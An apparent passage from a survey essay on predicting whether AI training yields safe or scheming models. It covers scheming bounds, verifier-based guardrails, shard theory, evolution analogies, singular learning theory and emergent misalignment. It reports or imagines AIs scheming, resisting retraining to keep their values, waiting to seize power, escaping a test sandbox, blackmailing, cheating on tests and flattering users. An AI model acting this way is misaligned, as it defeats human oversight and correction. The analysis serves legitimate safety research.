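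This is a better argument for describing mechanisms than the claim that no estimate is possible without them. But it works only if the developer knows how often her test is wrong. To measure that, she needs many models whose behavior she already knows, which frontier developers don't have. She also doesn't need a full description of the model she wants to benefit from a test. She only needs to describe something she can look for that bears on safety, such as a sign of danger.

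### Describing only the danger

A developer could therefore specify only what must be absent. If she worries most about scheming, she can use

P(unsafe) ≤ P(scheming) + P(unsafe and not scheming)

If she can show that the first term on the right is at most 2% and the second at most 3%, her model has at least a 95% chance of being safe, whatever else is true of it. The split is useful because she can learn more about the second term from ordinary experience. A model that isn't scheming has less reason to behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

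This is still a mechanistic specification, because whether a model schemes depends on why it performs well, and its performance alone can't settle that. But it is a small one, since the developer doesn't have to say what a good model would be like inside. Her main difficulty is showing that a network lacks a certain mechanism. This is harder than showing that the mechanism is present, which only requires finding it once, because she has to know that her search would have found it if it were there.

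It may be easier to look for something that scheming requires. Carlsmith argues that a schemer must understand the process that is training it (situational awareness), have goals that extend beyond the period over which training rewards it, and believe that doing well in training will help it gain power. P(scheming) therefore can't be higher than the probability that a model meets all three conditions.

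Carlsmith suggests that developers try to detect when situational awareness arises. Before then, a model with an unwanted goal will pursue that goal even when it conflicts with the task. The model loses reward as a result, so training pushes against the goal. Developers could therefore focus on the period before awareness, for example by searching for situations that bring out unwanted goals.

Checking for a necessary condition of scheming helps only when the condition is absent. A model that can assist with AI research will probably know a lot about how developers train models, so situational awareness will be present in many of the systems people most want to use. For those systems, the upper bound it gives on the probability of scheming is close to 100%. Developers would have to look at another condition, such as long-term goals, which are harder to detect than knowledge.

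Researchers could also look for signs of the scheming reasoning, since a schemer has to work out that it should play along and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith proposes putting models under time pressure and making them plan in writing that people can read. This would make secret reasoning harder to do and easier to find, but only to the extent that a model can't do that reasoning without writing it down.

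### Guarantees that leave the AI's mind undescribed

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, an approach meant to work without any description of the AI's mind. It has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI or its output satisfies the specification according to the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable", regardless of how developers trained it.

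If this worked, it would refute the premise that every estimate needs a mechanistic specification. It would also make the odds over training outcomes much less important, because the verifier could reject dangerous outputs from whatever model training produced. Developers would still want reasonable odds, because a system would be useless if the verifier rejected nearly all its outputs.

The uncertainty moves from the AI to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a proof covers n steps, and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds in reality with a probability of at least

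(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a thousand steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One of their answers is that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans to seize power would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. That may be true, but people also have to be able to check the model, and the knowledge inside such an AI might be as hard to inspect as the rest of it. They accept that it may be impossible to build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and verifying that the AI is safe in every case. This makes the model easier to trust, but it also makes safety harder to prove.

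They also rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They think a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, and admit that such guarantees take much expert labor even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software. Their most convincing examples are narrow, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the approach and notes that developers can also apply it to single parts of a system. For a general assistant, somebody would have to formally define harm for almost any situation.

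### Bounding harm with the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, develop a verifier that doesn't need a single trusted world model. They compare it to a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. That member may lose a vote on whether an action is dangerous, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it relies on its most worried member.

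Some theories are more plausible than others, so the mathematical version leaves out the least likely ones. The system starts with a prior probability for every theory and updates these as data come in. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this figure is never lower than the true probability of harm, provided that

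α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the risk of an action under them is 1%, 20% and 90% respectively. The weighted average risk is about 10%. With α at 0.1, the system drops the least likely theory and reports 20%. With α at 0.01, it keeps all three and reports 90%.

The researchers tried this in a simple game that lasts up to 25 rounds. In each round, an agent picks one of ten options and learns from the reward which features are valuable. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game "explodes" and ends, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated risk is too high.

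Over 10,000 games, the guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, it blocked little and the agent often died. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. The game had 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, which is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious.

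The guarantee is much harder to obtain in the real world because it requires the true theory to be on the list with a nonzero prior, and nobody can write such a list for everything an AI might affect. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial theories.

The data also have to contain information about harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory of what causes harm and a theory of what causes recorded harm make the same predictions, so no amount of data will distinguish them. The cautious method helps because it is likely to keep both theories. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at it.

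For some sets of rules, no guardrail can be perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rules. For some precisely stated rules, no such algorithm exists. A guardrail can still err on the side of blocking too much, and one that blocks everything will stop all forbidden outputs. But excessive blocking can create risks, for instance if it withholds a warning somebody needed.

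Exact calculations over many theories are also too slow for realistic problems. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a neural network to approximate them, so a developer could trust the guardrail only by trusting another trained model. They list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) deals with this second model more directly. People describe in ordinary language which events count as harmful, and the system allows for several interpretations of their descriptions. The guardrail withholds a prediction if making it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with giving no prediction. An increase from one in a thousand to two in a thousand counts about as much as an increase from one in a million to two in a million.

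The predictor is supposed to be indifferent to the consequences of its predictions, because otherwise it might distort its estimates of harm to bring about some outcome. This indifference is a property of how the model arrives at its outputs, as is being a pure predictor in Hubinger's microscope proposal. A developer who relies on the predictor's indifference has therefore specified part of an AI's mind, and needs reasons to expect that training will produce it.

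## Theories of how training forms values

Everyone in this dispute needs some way to predict what values a training setup will give a model, and some predictions are more informative than others. Suppose a developer adds to her training data a thousand conversations in which an assistant admits its mistakes. She may know the direction of the effect, that the model will admit its own mistakes more often. She may also know the size, for example that the rate will rise from 60% to 80%. The carry-over, meaning how this disposition will affect the model's behavior in new situations and as it becomes more capable, is the hardest to know. For example, it is hard to predict whether the model would still admit to sabotaging a project if the admission would get it shut down.

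To support a claim about odds, critics need to know more than whether a change in training makes a safe model more likely. The change might raise the probability from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 99%. A developer can't say whether the odds are good enough without knowing how likely a safe model becomes. She also needs to know whether the effect of training carries over to situations that training didn't include, because the most dangerous situations are among them. But she doesn't have to predict the model's values in detail, only how often training would produce safe ones.

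Proponents sometimes need to know only which way a change in training will move the model. Someone adjusting a shower only has to know which way to turn the tap, because she can feel the water. A developer with a reliable test for the training goal could likewise keep adjusting the training until her model passes. The universal safety claim would then imply that the model is safe in new situations too. But that claim applies only while the model still meets the goal, so if the model goes on learning, she needs the carry-over as well. Repeated adjustment might also teach the model to pass the test without meeting the goal.

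The pessimistic claim that training will almost certainly produce bad values is also a claim about odds, and it requires the same kind of evidence as the claim that most outcomes would be fine.

### How rewards build values in shard theory

Turner, Pope and other researchers use shard theory to explain how people and neural networks develop values. Filan (2023) introduced his interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will ruthlessly optimize one coherent goal or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Shard theory predicts mixed desires of this kind, at least at first.

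The theory starts from what a reward does to a network. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the network takes an action, receives a reward, and the training procedure makes this change:

change in weights = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward is just a number that scales each change to the network. It strengthens whatever computations led to the action, whether or not the developer intended them. If a robot reached a diamond because it was heading for something shiny, the reward strengthens its habit of heading for shiny things.

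Shards are the influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened. Each is active only in certain contexts, like Turner's fear of spiders, so an agent's behavior depends on which shards are active and how strong they are.

### Turner's diamond story

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner applies the theory to an imaginary AI that is meant to value diamonds. Someone had told him that his criticisms of outer and inner alignment were more specific than his discussion of alternatives, so he wrote out an alternative in Hubinger's training stories format. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. He asks only whether training could make an AI care about something its developers chose, so it doesn't matter in this story if the AI kills everyone.

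The training goal is an AI that makes lots of diamonds, though not necessarily as many as possible. This goal is loose and describes only the AI's behavior. But Turner's reasons for expecting diamonds depend on a mechanism, a strong diamond shard, which may exist alongside other shards. So even a leading critic of exact objectives needed a mechanism to explain why training would go well. This supports the proponents' demand for a mechanism, though not for much detail.

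Developers train a network to predict a large body of data that includes more about diamonds than usual. Then they train it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects these first stages to teach the network roughly the human concept of a diamond, on the hypothesis that different learners tend to pick up the same natural concepts.

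Next, a disposition attaches to the concept. The developers reward the robot for approaching a diamond it can see. Since the network already represents diamonds, Turner thinks the easiest change is to add something like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it". But other rules would earn the same reward, so the developers also penalize the robot for approaching other things:

| What is in front of the robot | Reward for approaching | Rule that this counts against |
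|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Positive | "Avoid everything" |
| A sapphire | Negative | "Approach gems" |
| Five chairs | Negative | "Approach objects" |
| A shiny white object that isn't a diamond | Negative | "Approach shiny things" |
| A small object that isn't a diamond | Negative | "Approach small things" |

Turner argues that the robot can't be faking its behavior to protect other values at this stage, because it doesn't know that it is in training. He also thinks the developers can make a few mistakes without serious harm. If someone accidentally rewards the robot for turning around near a wall, that slightly strengthens a harmless habit. The developers also don't have to decide how pure a diamond must be, because the robot will go most readily to typical ones.

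Mistakes that follow a pattern are a bigger problem. Nothing in the table counts against the rule "approach whatever the trainers take for a diamond". If the trainers regularly mistake a certain kind of glass for diamond, an agent that also approaches the glass will get more reward than one that follows the intended rule. The agent can learn to do this without understanding its trainers, as long as it can recognize the glass.

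Training then strengthens the disposition. The agent starts by walking to a diamond and moves on to harder tasks, such as winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. Every task ends beside a diamond. The agent also develops shards for playing games and seeking power, but the diamond shard gains the most because a diamond is present at every reward. When the developers offer it gambles, they penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, so it learns to prefer the larger expected number.

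Finally, the agent learns to predict how further training would change it and protects its values. It rejects plans that would make it care less about diamonds, because they would lead to fewer diamonds. It can test changes on a copy of itself and restore a backup if its values drift. It also settles conflicts between its shards. For example, a shard for looking at diamonds might make it stop at a nearby one and miss a chance to collect a hundred others. Collecting them first and looking afterward would serve both this shard and the one for collecting better, so the agent changes itself to act more consistently. Turner calls this a "values handshake".

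By then, the agent has been scheming for some time. When it first became able to steal diamonds, it was already smart enough to see that stealing would be unwise, so it waited until it could take over the world. Turner counts this as a success because the agent wants what its developers intended, although an agent that had learned to want glass could behave the same way.

Turner lists five open questions: whether shard theory is broadly right, how developers can make sure that the concept forms, how they can make sure that the shard forms, how they can make sure that the shard generalizes and that other shards don't remove it, and what happens when the AI's picture of the world changes. For instance, an AI that thought it was a robot may discover that it runs on a server farm, and it isn't clear what being "near" a diamond would mean to it then.

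Turner thinks the questions about the concept and the shard are the easiest to study, because they concern early training, long before the AI is dangerous. He cites experiments in which different image classifiers learned to classify the same examples in a similar order, so small models may help researchers understand the early training of larger ones. But the pattern disappeared on some artificial data. To determine whether the shard lasts, he says, researchers will probably need a better theory of how values form.

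### Soares's objections and Turner's answers

Nate Soares's first objection to the story is that rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds won't make it intelligent. Developers would have to add tasks that require thinking, and then the rewards would also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answers that his tasks already require thinking, and that he doesn't mind if the agent has other goals too.

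Soares also expects the agent to learn proxies, such as liking glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being near diamonds. Turner agrees that this is one of the main ways the story could fail. But he asks why the agent would learn these values instead of valuing diamonds, rather than in addition to it, and he thinks fairly simple changes to training could solve the problem.

The more serious disagreement is about what happens when the agent reflects on its values. Soares points out that many people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection endorse the unease.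 So even if we knew all of an agent's shards and their strengths, we might not be able to predict what it would end up wanting.

Turner answers that the agent will judge any change to its values by the values it has at the time. If it chooses mostly by how many diamonds will result, it won't adopt new values that lead to fewer. He thinks shards are in danger mainly when they directly oppose other strong shards, as mockery opposes kindness. A shard for diamonds and a shard for staples would conflict only over materials, which could be divided between them. He accepts that this needs much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

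The answer is good if the diamond shard is active while the agent reflects. But rewards strengthened that shard in mazes and games, and an agent thinking about its own design is in a very different situation. Turner himself says that the power-seeking shard might become more active after training and take control from the others. Soares therefore seems right to question whether the diamond shard's influence would carry over from training to reflection, but his objection doesn't show that this shard would usually lose. If the result of reflection is that sensitive to details, neither optimists nor pessimists can predict it.

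### Whether models come to want the reward itself

Turner uses shard theory to predict that an AI will value reward only weakly, because it can't think about its reward until it understands its training, and by then it already cares about other things. This assumes that the AI forms values before it learns what reward is, but a present-day language model that has read about reinforcement learning before it receives any rewards has the concept from the start.

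In 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get information related to the test. In a note to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a researcher said the models seemed to behave like an addict, who pursues the next dose cleverly but doesn't look far ahead. The researcher had expected early misbehavior to come instead from AIs with long-term plots or AIs pursuing crude proxies. A reply to the note quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to think that models wouldn't aim for reward. After seeing models knowingly cheat in training, he moved towards Christiano's prediction that they would crave reward.

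The incident doesn't refute shard theory. A model whose goal was to solve its task and a model whose goal was a high score could both have looked for the same information. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where solving the task and scoring well require different actions. But people who work on these questions professionally did not expect this kind of misbehavior, which is a reason to worry about the state of the theory.

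### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares think no account like Turner's can be trusted. They claim in their 2025 book that developers' intentions won't have a simple, predictable relationship to what an AI gets trained to do, which motivations it develops, or how it pursues them once it has more power. They call its eventual preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". In another passage, quoted in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they say that what AIs really want will be weird and surprising.

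One can predict that an AI's preferences will be bad without being able to predict what they will be, just as one can predict that a given lottery ticket will lose without knowing the winning number. The lottery prediction works because every ticket has the same small chance of winning. The claim about AI likewise requires training outcomes to be spread widely over possible preferences, which the counting arguments assumed but couldn't show. Yudkowsky and Soares offer evolution as evidence that outcomes are spread this way.

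*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, gives the example of squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and have young. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts because it wanted to pass on its genes, but it would need to understand winter, food and mating. It was far easier for natural selection to produce an instinct to hide nuts. In a few studies, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid.

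Yudkowsky and Soares think that training tends to find whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, and that this mechanism will stop matching the developers' intentions when the AI has more options. The human taste for sugar developed in much the same way. Sweet food was usually nutritious, and evolution could link pleasure to taste buds more easily than to the concept of nutrition. Taste was a good proxy for nutrition until people became smart enough to invent junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that chatbots that flatter vulnerable users into delusions have a drive to flatter instead of the desire to help that their developers wanted.

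One important difference is that our ancestors had no concept of nutrition for evolution to use, whereas a language model learns about helpfulness from text before anyone rewards it for being helpful. The AI in Turner's story likewise has the concept of a diamond before it gets any rewards. But Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument that doesn't depend on missing concepts. People's ratings don't clearly distinguish "do what helps the user" from "do what makes the user say you helped", so a model that understands both could learn either goal.

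### Whether the claim is testable and the analogy good

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the theory makes no definite predictions about existing AI. The three founded Mechanize, and they say critics tell them the company's work will destroy the world. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations outside the training data, and they rarely catch one plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendly behavior is weak evidence of its motives, since developers trained it to act that way. Barnett and his coauthors compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, but they consider the sinister ones implausible without specific evidence.

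Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence of "alien drives", including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, and flattered their users. The Mechanize founders reply that people do all these things. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it isn't very reassuring, because an AI with the motives of a human blackmailer could also be dangerous. The comparison with the coworker is also incomplete, because nobody trained her to seem friendly.

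They are more persuasive about the analogy itself. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every weight directly. They think this is much more like how a single brain learns. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, we can be fairly sure that she will come to think so too.

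Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference in another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, but draw the opposite conclusion. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. At two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights of the language model Llama 3.1 take up about a thousand times as much. Our ancestors had to seem like good friends to one another. The genome had no room for complete instructions for faking friendship, so making people who really were friendly was simpler. A language model's weights have room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, so gradient descent can make a model act friendly without making it really friendly.

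The two sides draw different predictions from the same fact. Direct control over every weight is a good reason to expect that a model will behave as trained in familiar situations. But a network with more capacity has more ways to produce that behavior, and these may differ in unfamiliar situations, much as a person raised to disapprove of lending at interest might still start a bank when she has the chance. So the Mechanize founders have the better argument about the direction and size of training's effect, but neither side has shown much about whether that effect carries over to unfamiliar situations.

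*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, another reply to the book, claims that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder chooses the traits she wants and watches for problems. People bred friendly dogs long before anyone understood genes, so breeders could predict the direction of their efforts. But dogs never became smarter than their owners, so their example doesn't show whether their friendliness would last if they did.

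### Singular learning theory

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one character complains that she has been hearing about evolution for fifteen years. She asks instead for research on the inductive biases of training, or on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years. The theory gives a formula for which of two solutions a learner should prefer, though it does not deal with values as such.

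The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates those probabilities as data come in. In neural networks, some changes to the weights have no effect on what the model does, contrary to an assumption of classical statistics. For example, if a neuron always outputs zero, the weights that carry its output to the next layer can take any value without changing the model's behavior. Solutions whose weights can change in many such ways occupy more of the space of possible weights.

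The learning coefficient, λ, measures this. Around a given solution, one can ask how much of the weight space has a loss within ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to

ε^λ

A solution with a smaller λ therefore keeps more of its volume. If the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squared weights, λ is 5. If it is a sum of eight, with two weights free to vary, λ is 4. At an ε of 0.01, the volumes are roughly in proportion to 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸, so the solution with two free weights has about a hundred times as much volume. The coefficient behaves somewhat like the length of the program a network learned, so it could tie the scheming debate's program counts to real weights.

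After n training examples, the theory gives each region of weights a score, called its free energy:

F ≈ n × L + λ × log(n)

L is the average loss of the best solution in the region. The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50:

| Training examples | F for the simple solution | F for the complex solution |
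|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 445 |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 |

With little data, the learner strongly favors the simple solution even though it is less accurate. At about 43,000 examples, it switches to the complex one. The theory therefore predicts sudden jumps between different kinds of solution during learning.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, describes a test of this in an interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. His team studied language models with about three million weights and found that training passed through four or five distinct stages, most of them hard to see in the loss. But Murfet says it is unclear whether jumps between stages matter in very large models. The theory describes Bayesian learning, and nobody has rigorously shown that it applies to the small steps of gradient descent.

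If the theory did apply, it would say something striking about scheming. Suppose an honest solution and a scheming one have exactly the same loss in training. Ignoring smaller terms, the formula gives

odds of honest over scheming = n^(λ of scheming − λ of honest)

With a million examples, a difference of 0.1 between the coefficients gives odds of about four to one, and a difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one. A large network may have coefficients far greater than 1, so even a small percentage difference between them would give nearly every run the same outcome. A developer would need to compare the coefficients very precisely before training to know which outcome to expect.

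### From data to structure

Recent work on singular learning theory tries to connect training data to what a network learns. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland argues that most alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data. For instance, training on examples of good answers uses the same procedure as training on internet text. The data shape the structures inside a network, and those structures determine how it behaves. If researchers understood both steps, they could choose data to produce the values they want, an approach he calls "patterning".

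His main tool is the susceptibility, which measures how fast some property of a model changes as one slightly changes the mix of training data. If h is the size of the change, then

new value of the property ≈ old value + h × susceptibility

If the susceptibility of a model's rate of honest answers to the share of legal text is −0.5, raising that share by two percentage points should lower the rate by about one point. For small changes, susceptibility therefore gives both the direction and the size of the effect, which is the kind of prediction both sides need. Large changes require further terms, and Hoogland only hopes that a few will be enough.

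The same approach can relate single examples to each other or to parts of a network. When Hoogland's team measured how examples in an image collection affected one another, the results reproduced known categories such as birds, snakes and aquatic mammals. In a language model, a similar measurement identified the attention heads that work together to continue repeated patterns. The team has also altered training data to try to remove a specific feature from a network. This work doesn't yet deal with values, but it does involve predicting what a network will contain from its data, and neither shard theory nor the evolution analogy can make such predictions numerically.

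### Why the formula may fail for large networks

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the formula is correct in the limit, as the amount of data grows without end for a fixed network, but may not describe real networks. These have so many weights that the approximation could be very bad at any realistic amount of data. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee a good approximation grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

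The formula also assumes that changing the weights along a free direction has no effect on the loss. If there is even a tiny effect, then with enough data the theory no longer counts that direction as free. The essay gives the example of approximating a large table of weights by multiplying two smaller ones. The formula works if each of the table's components is either large or exactly zero. In real networks the components shrink gradually, so that the thousandth might be about 6% of the first, and there is no clear cutoff between large and negligible ones. The essay reports that the formula then fails to predict even roughly how the free energy grows with more data.

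Its other example is a network that learns to add numbers on a clock face. A different theory correctly predicts this network's free energy by treating each neuron's weights as random draws from a fixed distribution. Singular learning theory would require the result to come from a region around a single solution, but it doesn't.

Even so, the essay praises the field's measurements. For example, estimates of the learning coefficient tracked the difference between networks that had memorized clock arithmetic and networks that had learned the rule. A measured quantity can be useful for prediction even if the theory that suggested it is wrong about why it works. But the odds of an honest model over a scheming one came from the formula, not a measurement, so they are only as reliable as the approximation.

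This theory also conflicts with Turner's story. A Bayesian learner ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the data come in, but Turner's story depends on order because the diamond shard has to form early and keep its advantage. One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* suspected that large networks may behave more like Bayesian learners, strengthening every rule that fits instead of the one that came first. The commenter was very unsure, and larger networks usually train on more data, which could restore the effect of order. Researchers could test this by training networks of different sizes on the same data in different orders.

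### What the theories would have to predict

To support a claim about odds with shard theory, researchers would have to use a network's concepts and reward schedule to predict, before training, which rule the agent will follow when the candidates conflict. For example, they would have to predict whether it will go to the diamond or the glass, and how much it will give up to get there. They could check such predictions on thousands of small agents. They would also have to predict which shards stay in control when an agent can reflect on its values and change them, but there are few good test cases for that.

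Yudkowsky and Soares would need a more specific forecast than that an AI's values will be strange. Their book suggests that a developer who trained a powerful AI twice might get different preferences each time. They could make this a proper forecast by predicting that training runs differing only in random seed will diverge in their values as models become more capable. If the runs stayed alike, that would be evidence against unpredictability, though not evidence of safety. The Mechanize founders would need to forecast good behavior in cases where a model could gain from misbehaving and had reason to think nobody would notice.

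Singular learning theorists would have to correctly predict which of two solutions a large network trained by gradient descent will learn when both fit the data. Susceptibilities would have to work for changes as large as those between successive generations of models.

A record of correct forecasts would give critics the evidence they lack, even without a description of how a safe model works. If 95 out of 100 forecasts of carry-over came true, a developer could be about 95% confident in the next forecast about a similar case. A more capable model isn't a similar case, so researchers would need to have made many of the 100 forecasts from weaker models and checked them on stronger ones.

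## Experiments on predicting the values that training produces

Nobody has such a record yet, but some experiments could go into one. For each, it matters whether the researchers predicted the result or explained it afterward. People can nearly always think of an explanation for a surprising result, and it may even be right, but it becomes a forecast only when someone uses it to predict a result they haven't seen.

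### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and went past, still dodging enemies competently.

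The researchers partly predicted this result, since they set out to produce failures of this kind and took two of their other tests from earlier proposals. One, based on an idea of Hubinger's, was a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. The other was a game that Barnett suggested in 2019, in which agents need keys to open chests and earn rewards only for opening them. Agents trained where keys were scarce still tended to collect every key first when there were twice as many keys as chests, although the extra keys were useless.

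So people could predict that an agent might learn to pursue something that merely correlated with the reward. They also correctly predicted that more varied training would help, but how much variety an agent needs was harder to predict. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved what the agents learned. In the maze, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a patch around the corner, and were somewhat surprised that agents kept relying on location until the patch was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level would later fetch coins from anywhere.

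Even in this simple game, people can easily misjudge what an agent has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, though it didn't seek out the coin. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

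With agents this small, a developer can try several amounts of variety and see what works, but she has to know what to vary. The researchers knew the coin's position was ambiguous because they had made it so. A language model's training data have countless features that occur together, and the biggest surprises so far have come from features that nobody had thought to separate.

### Two surprises in language models

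In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples of code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to respond in toxic ways to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or insecure code with an educational purpose. This was the original case of emergent misalignment, which Jose and Stastny later studied.

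Betley's team found the effect by chance, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. They rated the actual results "highly surprising", particularly the anti-human statements and the mention of Hitler. This survey is unusually good evidence about predictability because it recorded what experts expected before they knew the results.

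Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they could better guess what other training data would cause it. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a study from Imperial College London in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports caused it at higher rates than insecure code did. But checking for harmful examples would not predict every case, because *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) also reports the effect from harmless data in which a model states unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

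It is still hard to predict when the effect will occur and how large it will be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment across seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. If larger models are more susceptible, a developer who tested her data on a small model would be falsely reassured. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship with size, so this trend is uncertain.

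A forecast of the overall rate of misbehavior would also not show which kinds of misbehavior to expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in markedly different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behavior. A developer who correctly predicted that 5% of answers would be bad still wouldn't know whether her model had become rude or deceptive.

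Some of the early explanations have not held up well either. *An Emergent Mirage* found that the lengths of the responses in the training data largely explained why a few examples of good behavior had at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. With the lengths evened out, the researchers could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again.

Researchers also have competing explanations for the effect. One is that training on bad code pushes a model towards a malicious character it learned from its pretraining text. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow training erodes the model's safety training. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley's team also saw the effect in base models, which have no safety training.

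The other surprise was that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". Then they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud's team found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

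A person reading those numbers would have had no reason to predict anything about cats. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer who wants to predict which traits a model will pick up has to know how her training method changes the weights, as well as what is in the data.

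### Scoring data before training

If reading the data isn't enough, researchers can measure how a network responds to them. They can find directions in a network's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as flattery. Shifting the activity in one of these directions can make the model express the trait more strongly. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on the four traits tested. A trait's direction can therefore survive a lot of later training, which gives some reason to hope that measurements made beforehand will be informative. But steering only shows how a model behaves when someone shifts its activity deliberately, so predicting the effect of training also requires knowing whether the data will shift it the same way.

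Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict this without training the model. They ran the training examples through the untrained model and averaged its internal activity. Then they asked the model test questions while adding this average at every layer:

new activity = old activity + α × average activity on the training data

The number α sets the strength of the push. They tried this on datasets that secretly favored an animal, a place or a politician, after people and language models had removed anything that looked related. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target as its favorite:

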